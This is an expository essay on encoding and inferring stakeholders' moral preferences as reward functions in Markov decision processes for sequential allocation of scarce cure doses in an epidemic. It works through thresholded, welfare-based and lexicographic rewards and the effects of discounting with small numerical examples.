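# Encoding and Inferring Moral Preferences as Reward Functions in Sequential Resource Allocation

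## Sequential allocation, decision processes and moral preferences

In sequential allocation, someone distributes a scarce good over several rounds, and each round changes the situation in the next. For example, in an epidemic with one effective cure and too few doses, a public-health planner must decide each month which group gets doses. Those who get the first doses become immune, and some of those who wait fall ill and die, so the planner faces a different population in the second month. Allocating hospital beds and donor organs poses the same problem.

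People hold moral views about who should get priority and when that should change. A planner who wants to learn those views or act on them needs a precise way to write them down. One approach treats the allocation as a decision process and the view of each stakeholder (a person whose moral view the planner wants to represent) as a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to what happens in each round. Under assumptions that need defending, the stakeholder finds the plan with the higher total more acceptable.

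In *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), Chen, Williams and colleagues applied the approach to an imagined epidemic. They asked survey respondents to picture a deadly virus, a single cure that also immunises, and a supply so small that each phase of the programme serves only one of six groups: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, current and former military personnel, and essential workers. The groups overlap; for example, a 70-year-old veteran with diabetes belongs to three of them.

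### Why priorities may move

Someone may want caregivers to go first, because children depend on them, but think the elderly should come next once 90% of caregivers are immune. Chen and colleagues built their model around such shifts in priority. They cite a real one at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, which was cut off by flooding after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. In their brief account, the staff could not evacuate everyone, and over several days they moved from putting the most vulnerable first to seeking the greatest overall benefit.

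The journalist and physician Sheri Fink (2009) reconstructed those days from interviews and records. On the Tuesday, with water rising around the building, the doctors agreed that newborns in intensive care, pregnant mothers and critically ill adults should leave first, since the heat would endanger them most. The backup generators failed at about two o'clock the next morning. Later that morning the staff sorted the more than 100 remaining patients into three categories, putting those who could sit up or walk at the front of the line and the very ill at the back. In an interview in KPBS's *During Katrina, 'Memorial' Doctors Chose Who Lived, Who Died* (2013), Fink described how doctors in a disaster sometimes stop doing everything they can for each patient and adopt a "population-based approach".

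The doctors were already reasoning about overall benefit on Tuesday, when their meeting also put patients with Do Not Resuscitate orders last. The doctor who proposed this told Fink that these patients had the "least to lose". Circumstances also changed between the two days. On Tuesday the doctors expected rescuers to empty the building within hours, so the ranking seemed to decide only who would wait in the heat. By Wednesday morning the power was gone, staff had carried patients down dark stairwells, and most of the intensive-care patients had already left. A doctor who wanted throughout to save as many lives as possible could have supported both rankings. Memorial is therefore good evidence that priorities can reverse within a day, but it is weaker evidence of a change in anyone's underlying principles.

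### Three families of principles

Chen and colleagues sort the principles that bioethicists use to justify emergency priorities into three families. Prioritarian principles put the most vulnerable first, whatever the cause of their vulnerability, judged by how badly they would fare without the good. Distributive principles aim at the most benefit overall, which can mean serving patients who are likely to survive if treated, or people whose survival helps others. Restorative principles give priority to people who are owed something for what they have done, such as past service or responsible behaviour.

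Each of the six groups in the survey represents one family of moral concerns. The elderly and the medically vulnerable represent the prioritarian concern. Caregivers and essential workers represent the distributive concern because caregivers are useful to their families and essential workers to society. The military and people who complied with health advice have restorative claims.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reviews the bioethics literature and lists four principles: maximising benefit, treating people equally, promoting instrumental value and helping the worst off. Chen and colleagues' sorting has two drawbacks. It combines the first and third principles into one family, although a doctor who picks the patient with the best odds and an official who picks the nurse are not obviously doing the same thing. Chen and colleagues also leave out equal treatment, and the lotteries that would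 express it, arguing that hospitals and governments in an emergency almost always favour some groups over others.

The title of their paper borrows from an older line of work. Elster, in *Local Justice* (1992), studied how transplant programmes, draft boards, colleges and employers choose who gets a scarce good or bears a necessary burden. He defined local justice as the "decentralized in-kind allocation of scarce goods and necessary burdens" (quoted in Pies and Viebranz, 2007, *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*). It is local because each institution settles its own rules for its own good, and a rule that suits kidneys may not suit school places. Elster mainly studied which principles institutions use in practice. These included lotteries, queues, status, need, efficiency and past contribution, and institutions nearly always mixed them. He also warned that a long run of locally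 fair decisions can treat one person very unfairly, because nobody coordinates the decisions or compensates an applicant whom one institution after another turns down.

Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives three of these principles a mathematical form. If w is how well a person fares, an institution can serve whoever has the lowest w beforehand, whoever will have the highest w afterwards, or whoever gains the most. Suppose a hospital has one dose left and three patients, and w is the chance of survival. The dose would raise the first patient's chance from 0.1 to 0.2, the second's from 0.4 to 0.9 and the third's from 0.9 to 0.95. The hospital would treat the first patient if it went by greatest need, the second if it went by greatest gain, and the third if it went by best final outcome. Das does not rank the principles. Transplant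 programmes commonly favour sicker patients even where treating healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. One reason, according to Das, is that people do not want to live in a society that could abandon them.

A group's place in the queue does not always reveal the principle behind it. Planners who give priority for doses to people who followed health advice may be repaying them or, if they announced the rule in advance, trying to improve future compliance. Pies and Viebranz report Elster's more general point that many schemes rewarding past contributions exist for their future effects.

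### The decision process

A model of the planner's problem has to connect each round with the next. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change states, and rewards. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) contrasts MDPs with the "myopic" decision systems common in work on algorithmic fairness, which take cases one at a time and ignore how each decision affects later ones.

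A small example shows the parts of a sequential allocation problem. Two groups, A and B, are equal in size and share no members, and nobody dies while waiting. In each of three phases, the planner serves one group, raising the share of its members who have received the cure by 0.2. Both shares start at zero. If each group has 1,000 members, the planner delivers 200 doses per phase.

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. In the full epidemic model, Chen and colleagues record the shares of each group that are cured, still susceptible and dead. With two groups and no deaths, the share served in each group is enough, so s = (x_A, x_B), and the starting state is (0, 0).

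An action, a, is the allocation made in one phase. Chen and colleagues write it as the fraction of the phase's doses that goes to each group, so serving A is (1, 0) and serving B is (0, 1). The letters A and B are also shorthand for these actions.

The transition rule gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Although transitions can involve chance in general, Chen and colleagues assume they are deterministic, so every such probability is 0 or 1. They argue that the planner can accurately estimate the effect of an allocation across many thousands of people. The small example is also deterministic, since serving A in state (0.2, 0) always leads to (0.4, 0).

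The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The designer must therefore include in the state any history that matters to stakeholders. For example, the pair (0.2, 0.2) does not record which group went first, so if a stakeholder cares about that, the state needs an extra entry for it.

A trajectory, τ, is one sequence of states and allocations, written (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) up to the state that follows the last action. Three phases with two choices each allow eight plans. Three of them are enough to separate most of the moral questions at issue:

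| Plan | Start | After phase 1 | After phase 2 | After phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| AAB | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| BAA | (0, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

All three plans deliver the same number of doses. AAA and AAB differ only in the last phase, in whether A keeps receiving the cure after 40 per cent of its members have it. AAB and BAA end in the same state, with the same people served, but differ in who had to wait. Anyone who judges plans only by their final state must therefore be indifferent between AAB and BAA. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* opposes this approach and argues that trajectories themselves should be morally appraised, whereas earlier work on fair algorithms had concentrated on ideal end states.

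A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so π(s) = a. Unlike a plan, it covers states that may never arise. In a deterministic model, a policy and a starting state produce exactly one trajectory. For example, the policy "serve A until its share reaches 0.4, then serve B" yields AAB from (0, 0). The planner's priority switches from A to B in the third phase, but the policy stays the same, so a fixed rule can reproduce the kind of reversal that Memorial's staff went through.

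The remaining parts concern value. A reward, r, is the number the model assigns to one step. Nashed and colleagues attach it to a state and an action; for Chen and colleagues it is the rise, from one state to the next, in the moral worth a stakeholder gives to the state of affairs, written here as Φ(s). The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor, γ, that changes the weight of later ones. With rₜ for the reward in phase t, and with the convention that Chen and colleagues use, the return over T phases is

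G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, for t = 1 to T.

For three phases, the return is γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃. If γ is 0.9, the three rewards are multiplied by 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so a gain is worth more the sooner it comes. If γ is 1, timing does not affect a reward's weight. Many textbooks leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides every return by γ and does not change the ranking of plans. When transitions involve chance, a policy can produce different returns, so the planner compares expected returns.

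Nashed and colleagues note that models with a fixed last round often set the discount factor γ to 1, while models that run forever need a γ below 1 to keep the total reward finite. In a moral model, this is also an ethical choice, because a γ below 1 means that serving someone this month counts for more than serving the same person next month, a view that a stakeholder may not share.

### Encoding a view and inferring one

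In an MDP, the rewards are usually given, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. When moral preferences are involved, the reward itself has to be determined, and a planner can approach this in two ways.

Encoding starts from a stated moral view. For example, an ethics board might declare that group A comes first until 40 per cent of it has the cure, and that group B comes next. The modeller then writes a reward function that scores plans that follow this rule higher than plans that do not. Mistakes arise in translating the rule into a reward function, and the board can inspect the resulting plans and object.

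Inference works in the opposite direction, from choices to the reward function that might explain them. A stakeholder who says that AAB is more acceptable than AAA may think that B's members matter more at every stage, that A has had enough by the third phase, or that the widening gap between the groups is unfair in itself. One answer cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the same person also prefers AAA to BBB, the first explanation becomes doubtful, but the other two remain possible. Chen and colleagues take this approach, asking each respondent to compare 20 pairs of plans.

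A planner can also infer values from allocations that institutions have already made, much as Elster tried to infer principles of justice from the rules that institutions follow. The economist Alvin Roth (1993) described a problem with this approach in a review of *Local Justice*. American transplant rules gave priority for time on the waiting list, and some doctors began to list unborn fetuses so they would accumulate waiting time before birth. This changed the allocations without any change in the rule, so values inferred from them would have reflected both the doctors' tactics and the rule makers' principles. The rule makers then revised the rule, and Roth suggested that the history of such revisions may be a better guide to the rules' purpose.

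Even perfect inference would recover only what a stakeholder thinks, which may not be right. Chen and colleagues say that their survey of online crowdworkers is not an argument for crowdsourcing high-stakes moral decisions. Das gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s which patients would get access to dialysis. It relied heavily on judgments of social worth, which tended to reflect economic status. A reward function inferred without error from that committee's choices would still favour wealthier patients.

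## Turning a moral view into states, features and a reward function

An inferred reward function can include only the concerns that the modeller's setup can represent. Before stakeholders answer any questions, the modeller has chosen which groups to track, what to record about each one and what form the function can take. The epidemic model that Chen and colleagues built is simple enough that the drawbacks of each choice are easy to see.

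### Groups and states

The state contains the cured, susceptible and dead shares of each group i, written xᵢ, vᵢ and dᵢ, so six groups give 18 numbers. To work out how an allocation changes these shares, Chen and colleagues created an artificial population of 10,000 adults from American health, employment and census data and simulated it person by person. In each phase, a susceptible person may catch the virus and die, and a person who is not yet immune may receive the cure. The researchers then treat the resulting shares as certain.

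Treating the average outcome as certain is safer for large groups than for small ones. If each of 5,000 people had an independent 10% chance of dying, about 500 would die, with a standard deviation of 21. Among 50 people, the average would be 5 deaths with a standard deviation of 2, or about 40% of the average. A real epidemic is harder to predict than this because infections are not independent, since one causes others. Because every plan has exactly one outcome, a stakeholder also cannot express a preference for a safe plan over a gamble with the same average result.

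Since the groups overlap, a single dose can raise several served shares. The simplest state value multiplies each group's served share by a weight, wᵢ, and adds the results, so one dose for an elderly veteran with diabetes earns three rewards. A modeller who uses this sum assumes that a person's claims to treatment are additive. Some stakeholders may think that old age is a reason to treat someone early but that diabetes adds nothing to an elderly person's claim. To represent this view, the modeller would need a separate group for people who are both elderly and diabetic.

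Weights on shares also have to be corrected for group size before they can be compared. Suppose the population contains 2,000 elderly people and 700 veterans, and both groups have a weight of 10. Curing an elderly person who belongs to no other group raises the elderly share by 1/2,000, which adds 0.005 to the reward. Curing a veteran who belongs to no other group raises the military share by 1/700, which adds about 0.014, nearly three times as much. A stakeholder who values everyone's cure equally would need weights in proportion to group size, and a planner might mistake the resulting low weight on veterans for a low opinion of military service.

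### Choosing features is a moral choice

Chen and colleagues chose their groups based on moral principles, and they contrast this with a method by Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) that learns which features of a context influence people's ethical judgments. Picking the groups in advance makes the results easier to interpret, since a high weight on caregivers points to a particular principle. But if a stakeholder cares about something that no feature represents, that concern distorts the weights of the existing features.

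The medically vulnerable group, for example, includes people with cancer, people with diabetes and pregnant women. A respondent who, like the doctors at Memorial, would put pregnant women first can only raise the weight on the whole group. The list also has no group for the young, so someone who thinks people with more years ahead of them should come first can only lower the weight on the elderly. At least one respondent objected in writing to giving scarce medicine to people with fewer years left to live.

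Nashed and colleagues warn that if designers leave an ethically relevant detail out of the state, the policy cannot distinguish between situations that are equally good for the task but morally very different. They add that designers seldom publish their reasons for choosing one set of state factors over another, so outsiders have little to criticise.

Designers leave things out partly because each added detail multiplies the number of possible states. Recording only the share served in each of the six groups, to the nearest tenth, gives 11⁶ states, or about 1.8 million. Recording the share of deaths in each group as well raises the number to about 83 billion. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare short plans. Three phases with six choices each allow only 216 plans from any starting state. This let them include deaths in the state, although they left deaths out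 of the reward.

### Deaths as a missing feature

Each survey question told respondents how many people in each group would be cured, would die and would remain susceptible under each plan. The reward function that Chen and colleagues fitted to the answers depends only on the cured shares, x₁ to x₆. If a respondent chose the plan with fewer deaths, the fitted function could reflect that choice only through the weight it gives each group and the cured share it treats as enough for that group.

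Suppose people can die in the two-group example, with 1,000 members per group and 200 doses per phase. In each phase, after the doses are given, 10% of A's uncured members and 1% of B's die. If the planner serves A in the first phase, 90 people die in that phase; if the planner serves B, 108 die. A respondent who simply wants the fewest deaths chooses A, and so does a respondent who thinks A's members deserve the cure more. The inferred weight on A would be high for both. If A's death rate then fell to 1%, the first respondent would stop favouring A, but the weight inferred from their earlier answers would still be higher for A than for B.

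Over three phases, AAB and BAA both cure 400 members of A and 200 of B, but about 207 people die under AAB and about 237 under BAA, because A's members wait longer under BAA. Any state value based on cured shares gives the two final states the same score. A respondent who consistently picked AAB to save 30 lives would therefore seem to be answering at random or, if the model discounts later rewards, to be impatient.

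A simple fix is to add the total number of deaths, D, to the state and subtract mD from the state value, where m is the moral penalty for one death. Counting deaths once for the whole population avoids counting a member of three groups three times. It also treats all deaths as equally bad, so a stakeholder who disagrees would need a separate m for each group.

### Fixed weights and thresholds

With the features settled, the modeller has to choose the form of Φ(s), the moral worth of a state. The linear form is

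Φ(s) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

If later rewards are not discounted, the increases in Φ from each phase add up to its final value minus its starting value, so in an example that starts from (0, 0) we only need to score the final state. Discounting breaks this equality, and its effects belong with the question of order. From here on, we assume that nobody dies, as in the original small example.

Let the weights be 15 for A and 10 for B. At 0.2 per phase, serving A adds 15 × 0.2 = 3 to the score and serving B adds 10 × 0.2 = 2, no matter how often the planner has already served either. AAA therefore scores 15 × 0.6 = 9, and AAB scores 15 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 8.

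The linear form suits someone with a fixed order of priority who thinks the last member of A has as strong a claim as the first. It cannot express the view that A has had enough, or a preference for sharing. With three phases to distribute, the best plan gives all three to whichever group has the higher weight, and at equal weights all eight plans tie. No choice of weights makes AAB better than the other plans that end in the same state, or makes that state strictly better than the end states of both AAA and BBB.

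To let priorities move, Chen and colleagues gave each group a threshold, cᵢ:

Φ(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ min(xᵢ, cᵢ).

Here min(xᵢ, cᵢ) is the smaller of the two numbers. Each extra share of the group cured counts at the rate wᵢ up to the threshold, after which further cures for the group add nothing. In a poster on the same model, Chen and colleagues describe a group past its threshold as "well-cured".

The weights stay at 15 and 10, and the thresholds are now 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. AAA earns 3, 3 and 0, for a total of 6, because the third phase takes A from 0.4 to 0.6, and progress above the threshold earns no reward. AAB earns 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8. AAB now ranks above AAA although the weights are the same, and the planner does best by serving A twice and then B. The thresholded form can therefore encode the ethics board's rule.

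Taken literally, the thresholded form is a strange moral view to hold about a deadly epidemic. After six phases, two for A and four for B, both groups are at their thresholds and Φ has reached its maximum of 14. Yet 60% of A and 20% of B are still without the cure, and giving it to them has no value, so discarding the remaining doses would be just as good. A threshold makes most sense when a group is valued for what it does for others, as when enough caregivers are immune to look after the children who depend on them. It makes less sense for the medically vulnerable, since a patient who has not had the cure gains nothing from the 40% who have. The form is easier to defend as an approximation over a few phases, where zero means "much less than before".

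The shape also limits what we can learn from the data. As long as the weights are not negative, each group's curve rises and then goes flat, so it is concave, meaning that no cure adds more value than the one before it. Averages of these curves are concave too, whatever the respondents think. Chen and colleagues observe this shape in their respondents' average curves and remark that it fits the intuition of diminishing benefits, but it is not evidence that the respondents hold that intuition. With one weight and one threshold per group, the model cannot represent the belief that curing a tenth of the essential workers achieves little and that the benefit comes once half of them can return to work.

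### More pieces

A spline, a function made of polynomial pieces joined together, can represent it. In Chen and colleagues' general version, each piece has its own weights and applies within a box, which is a range of served shares for every group. A's weight could fall from 15 to 8 at a share of 0.4 instead of dropping to zero, and the essential workers' weight could start low and rise.

Their definition doesn't cover every plan as written. They list the boxes in sequence, so with the thresholds above, the first box covers states where A is below 0.4 and B is below 0.8, and the second covers states where both are above those thresholds. The plan AAA ends at (0.6, 0), which is in neither box. A full grid fixes this by including every combination of ranges. With two ranges for each of six groups, it has 64 boxes.

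If the reward is linear within each box and has no jumps at the borders, A's priority cannot depend on how B is doing, however many boxes there are. Where two neighbouring boxes meet along the line x_A = 0.4, their linear pieces must agree at every value of x_B, so the weight on B must be the same on both sides. Crossing A's threshold therefore cannot change the value of serving B, and the same argument holds at every other border. To let one group's priority depend on another's position, the modeller has to allow jumps, use curved pieces with a term such as x_A × x_B, or draw the borders differently, for instance along the line x_A = x_B.

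Extra pieces also require more data. Three ranges per group would mean three weights and two thresholds for each group, or 30 numbers in all, compared with 12 in the thresholded form. Thirty numbers are a lot to learn from 20 answers. Even so, *Modeling and Learning Dynamic Moral Judgments towards Allocations in High-stakes Domains* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses piecewise linear rewards.

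### Welfare functions

So far every weight belongs to a named group. Welfare economists more often judge the whole distribution, using a welfare function that combines how well each party fares, u₁ to uₙ, into one number. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) proposes such functions as a general way to write fairness into automated decisions. The modeller still has to decide what u measures, which could be money or years of healthy life. In the small example, u is the share of each group that is served. If it were the share still alive, deaths would enter the welfare function directly.

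The sum of the results expresses the view that only the total matters. Maximin, which Chen and Hooker trace to the philosopher John Rawls, scores a distribution by its lowest result. The Nash product multiplies the results together, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Chen and Hooker connect the three through alpha fairness,

W(u) = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

with Σᵢ log uᵢ taking its place when α is 1. An α of 0 gives the sum, an α of 1 ranks distributions as the Nash product does, and as α grows without limit the ranking approaches maximin.

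Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair solution to have three properties. Efficiency means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Impartiality means that equals are treated equally. Equity means that the outcome improves when some benefit moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one, provided the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Without the efficiency requirement, as the survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, giving nothing to anyone would count as highly as giving everyone the same positive amount.

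The generalised Gini welfare function has all three properties. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum,

W(u) = ω₁u₍₁₎ + ω₂u₍₂₎ + … + ωₙu₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest result and the weights are positive, decrease from left to right and add up to 1. The largest weight always goes to whoever is doing worst at the time. As ω₁ approaches 1 the function approaches maximin, and as the weights become equal it approaches the average. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, AAA scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and AAB scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26.

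The table scores the four possible final distributions after three phases. Each row has its own scale, so only the order of scores within a row matters. BAA gets the same scores as AAB.

| State value | AAA (0.6, 0) | AAB (0.4, 0.2) | BBA (0.2, 0.4) | BBB (0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = (15, 10) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Thresholded, c = (0.4, 0.8) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
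| Maximin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Generalised Gini, ω = (0.7, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The thresholded form ranks AAB above AAA because A has already received enough, while maximin, the Nash product and the Gini function do so because B has too little. A stakeholder's choice of AAB over AAA is therefore not evidence for one reason over the other.

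The last four rows also give AAB and BBA the same score, because exchanging A's result with B's makes no difference to an impartial function. Siddique and colleagues openly accept this and assume that all parties have equal claims. In the epidemic, that assumption would exclude what the survey asks about, such as whether caregivers should come before veterans. One remedy is a weighted Nash product, which gives each result its own exponent. With exponents of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, AAB scores about 0.30 and BBA about 0.26, so A has priority, but the score is still zero if either group receives nothing.

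Each function has awkward cases. Maximin rewards only improvements for the worst-off group, so from (0.2, 0.4) a phase spent on B adds nothing to the score. With six groups that share no members, three phases starting from zero always leave at least three groups without a dose, so both maximin and the Nash product score every plan zero. The Nash product does avoid the earlier problem with group size, because counting people instead of shares multiplies all its scores by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

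Chen and Hooker also discuss a function that applies a threshold to the gap between parties. Anyone within a distance Δ of the worst-off party gets special priority, and beyond that distance only the total counts. With Δ at 0.3, AAA scores 0.6 and AAB scores 0.7. The stakeholder has to say how large a gap is tolerable, which is perhaps easier than choosing α. But while B is at 0.2, raising A from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't change the score, because both groups are still within Δ of the lowest result. Chen and Hooker point out this insensitivity and remedy it by raising the lowest result first, then the second lowest, and so on. In a longer survey of equity criteria, Chen and Hooker (2021) observe that people understand fairness in several ways, none of which has a generally accepted mathematical form.

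### Welfare when chance is involved

The functions above become harder to use once a plan can have more than one outcome. Suppose the planner tosses a coin between AAA and BBB. Each group's expected share is 0.3. If the planner scores the expected shares, maximin gives 0.3 and the Nash product gives 0.09, both higher than the scores for AAB. If the planner scores each possible outcome and then averages, both functions give 0, because one group gets nothing in either outcome.

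Some researchers score the outcomes and others score the expected results. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average welfare of the outcomes, and prove that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the expected results, arguing that averaging welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment, and notes that this score does not break down into one reward per step. The choice is partly moral. Someone who thinks a fair lottery treats people equally will want to score what each group could expect, while scoring outcomes suits someone who cares about who actually gets the cure.

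In the deterministic epidemic model, the disagreement disappears unless the planner randomises. The state already includes the served shares, so any welfare function of them can be used as Φ.

Siddique and colleagues (2020) trained one policy for one fixed set of Gini weights. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) learn a set of fair policies, so a planner can choose one after finding out what weights the stakeholders want. They also show that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, as with the coin toss. These methods improve the computation, but a planner still has to learn from people what the weights should be.

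### When one group's claim depends on another's

A state value is separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one group alone. The linear and thresholded forms are both separable. Under the thresholded form, raising A's share from 0 to 0.2 is worth 3 whether B is at 0 or 0.8. Many people would value the two cases differently, since the dose opens a gap between the groups in the first case and narrows one in the second. Under the Gini function with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the same rise is worth 0.06 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

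The thresholded form can penalise equality. Moving from (0.4, 0) to (0.2, 0.2) closes the gap, but the value falls from 6 to 5 because A has the higher weight and neither group has passed its threshold. The Gini value rises from 0.12 to 0.20 for the same move.

If some members of A also belong to B, doses for A raise B's share as well, and the extra reward stops once B has passed its threshold. The value of a phase spent on A can then depend on B, but only because some of the doses go to B's members. The reward function still has no term for the gap between the groups.

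A separable function can still favour balance. *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) uses the logarithm of the Nash product, which is a sum of one term per party, and rewards each allocation by how much it raises that sum. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, it first adds a small constant, ε, to each party's benefit. Applied to the served shares with ε at 0.01, the first phase for a group is worth 3.04, the second 0.67 and the third 0.40, so the planner spreads the doses without comparing the groups. Lowering ε to 0.001 strengthens the case for reaching a group that has had nothing, because the first phase is then worth 5.30 and the second 0.69.

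Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cap each party's benefit at what it asked for, using the same min function as the thresholded form. Their cap means that a supplier gains nothing by sending more than a customer ordered, whereas cᵢ in the epidemic model is a stakeholder's judgment about how much is enough for other people.

No separable form, including the logarithm, can express an objection to the gap itself. A planner can test for such an objection by adding a third group, C, that shares no members with the others, and asking a respondent whether the next phase should go to A or to C. The planner asks this first with B's share at 0.2 and then at 0.8, keeping everything else the same. If Φ is separable, B's share contributes equally to both options and cannot affect the answer. A respondent who reliably picks C in the first case and A in the second has a view that no set of weights and thresholds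 will fit.

### One aim strictly above another

All these functions convert every good and bad outcome into the same unit, which Nashed and colleagues regard as a challenge in its own right. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can do this in a principled way, and some stakeholders will refuse to try. They may hold that the planner should first minimise deaths and consider the groups' other claims only to break ties.

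Such a view is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The modeller can write it as a list of values, here (−D, Σᵢ wᵢ min(xᵢ, cᵢ)), and compare the lists entry by entry. With the death rates used earlier, about 189 people die under AAA and about 207 under AAB. A stakeholder with this view therefore chooses AAA, although AAB scores higher on the second entry, 8 to 6.

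*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows when a view needs a list of numbers instead of a single number. It builds on a theorem by Hausner (1954) about preferences between lotteries. The key assumption is continuity, which holds if, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A person who gives up continuity but keeps the other standard axioms can still rank gambles by expected value, provided the values are lists compared lexicographically. In the paper's simple "Safety First" case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

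In the deterministic epidemic model, a single number can imitate this. The second entry never exceeds 14, and any difference in deaths is at least one, so setting the penalty for a death, m, at 15 makes deaths decisive whenever two plans differ in them. The imitation fails once there is risk. With m at 15, a one-in-a-million chance of a death lowers the expected reward by only 0.000015. A tiny gain in cures can outweigh that, but the strict stakeholder would still refuse. Raising m makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero.

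Under risk, the strict view also means that the second aim would hardly ever matter, because two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk of death. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a compromise by Wray and colleagues (2015), who let the planner give up a limited amount of a higher aim for a lower one. If the stakeholder allowed a slack of 20 deaths, the planner could choose AAB over AAA, accepting 18 more deaths so that some doses go to B. The stakeholder would then have to say how many deaths B's claim can justify, which is the kind of trade-off the strict ranking was meant to avoid.

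## Rewards that depend on order and history

A stakeholder may think it fairer to serve B first (BAA) than last (AAB). A reward function can represent that judgment only if the return depends on more than a plan's initial and final states.

### Adding up gains

Because Chen and colleagues reward each phase with the rise in Φ, the return over three phases with γ at 1 is

G(τ) = [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁).

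Φ(s₂) and Φ(s₃) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This happens for any Φ and any number of phases. Replacing the thresholded form with the Gini function, for example, still gives a return that does not depend on the route.

With the earlier weights (15 and 10) and thresholds (0.4 and 0.8), AAB and BAA therefore both score 8. A discount factor of 0.9 separates them:

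AAB: 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 2 = 6.588

BAA: 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 3 = 6.417

Collecting the terms for each state shows where the difference comes from:

G(τ) = γ³Φ(s₄) − γΦ(s₁) + (1 − γ)[γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃)].

The final state contributes 5.832 to both scores. The intermediate states contribute 0.756 under AAB and 0.585 under BAA, because AAB reaches a high Φ sooner. Order therefore matters only because the score is higher when the larger gains come sooner.

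Discounting cannot represent every preference about order. The plan ABA scores 6.507, between the other two. All three plans earn 3 in two phases and 2 in the phase that goes to B, so they differ only in when they lose one point. The discounted loss is γ under BAA, γ² under ABA and γ³ under AAB. Chen and colleagues require only that γ is positive, so a modeller could set it to 1.1, which would rank BAA first. But ABA always ranks second unless γ is exactly 1, when all three plans tie, because γ² lies between γ and γ³. No discount factor can therefore reproduce the preference of a stakeholder who likes ABA best because the groups take turns.

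Changing γ also affects the ranking of plans with different final states. Without discounting, BBA scores 7 and AAA scores 6, but AAA scores higher when γ is below about 0.77. A modeller who lowers γ to represent a preference about order may therefore misrepresent the stakeholder's view of the outcomes.

Chen and colleagues estimate weights and thresholds from the survey answers but choose γ themselves, so they decide how much order matters. They report that participants' preferences are "history- and impact-dependent". Their model supports this in a limited sense. Past allocations determine the share of each group that has the cure, and those shares determine which group should come next, so two histories that produce the same shares have the same effect on every later choice. The survey can therefore provide evidence that priorities shift as more people get the cure, but the fitted rewards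 cannot show whether participants care who had to wait.

### Adding up states

In their 2022 poster on the same model, Chen and colleagues defined the return by adding up the state values, each multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹, instead of the gains. The table compares the two definitions with γ = 1, counting the three states that each plan reaches.

| Plan | Φ after each phase | Sum of gains | Sum of state values |
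|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 15 |
| AAB | 3, 6, 8 | 8 | 17 |
| BAA | 2, 5, 8 | 8 | 15 |

Under the poster's definition, AAB scores higher than BAA even without discounting, and AAA ties with BAA although it ends in a worse state. A gain in the first phase counts three times because it persists in all three states, while a gain in the last phase counts once. This makes sense for a good that helps people month by month, such as protection from infection, but less sense for a stakeholder who only wants people to get the cure eventually.

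The tie between AAA and BAA also depends on when the counting stops. If the modeller counts one more phase with no doses, AAA rises to 21 and BAA to 23. The idle phase adds nothing to the sum of gains. The two definitions agree on the ranking if γ is below 1 and the counting never stops. If Φ starts at zero, the sum of state values then equals the sum of gains divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.9, AAB scores 65.88 and BAA 64.17, ten times their earlier returns.

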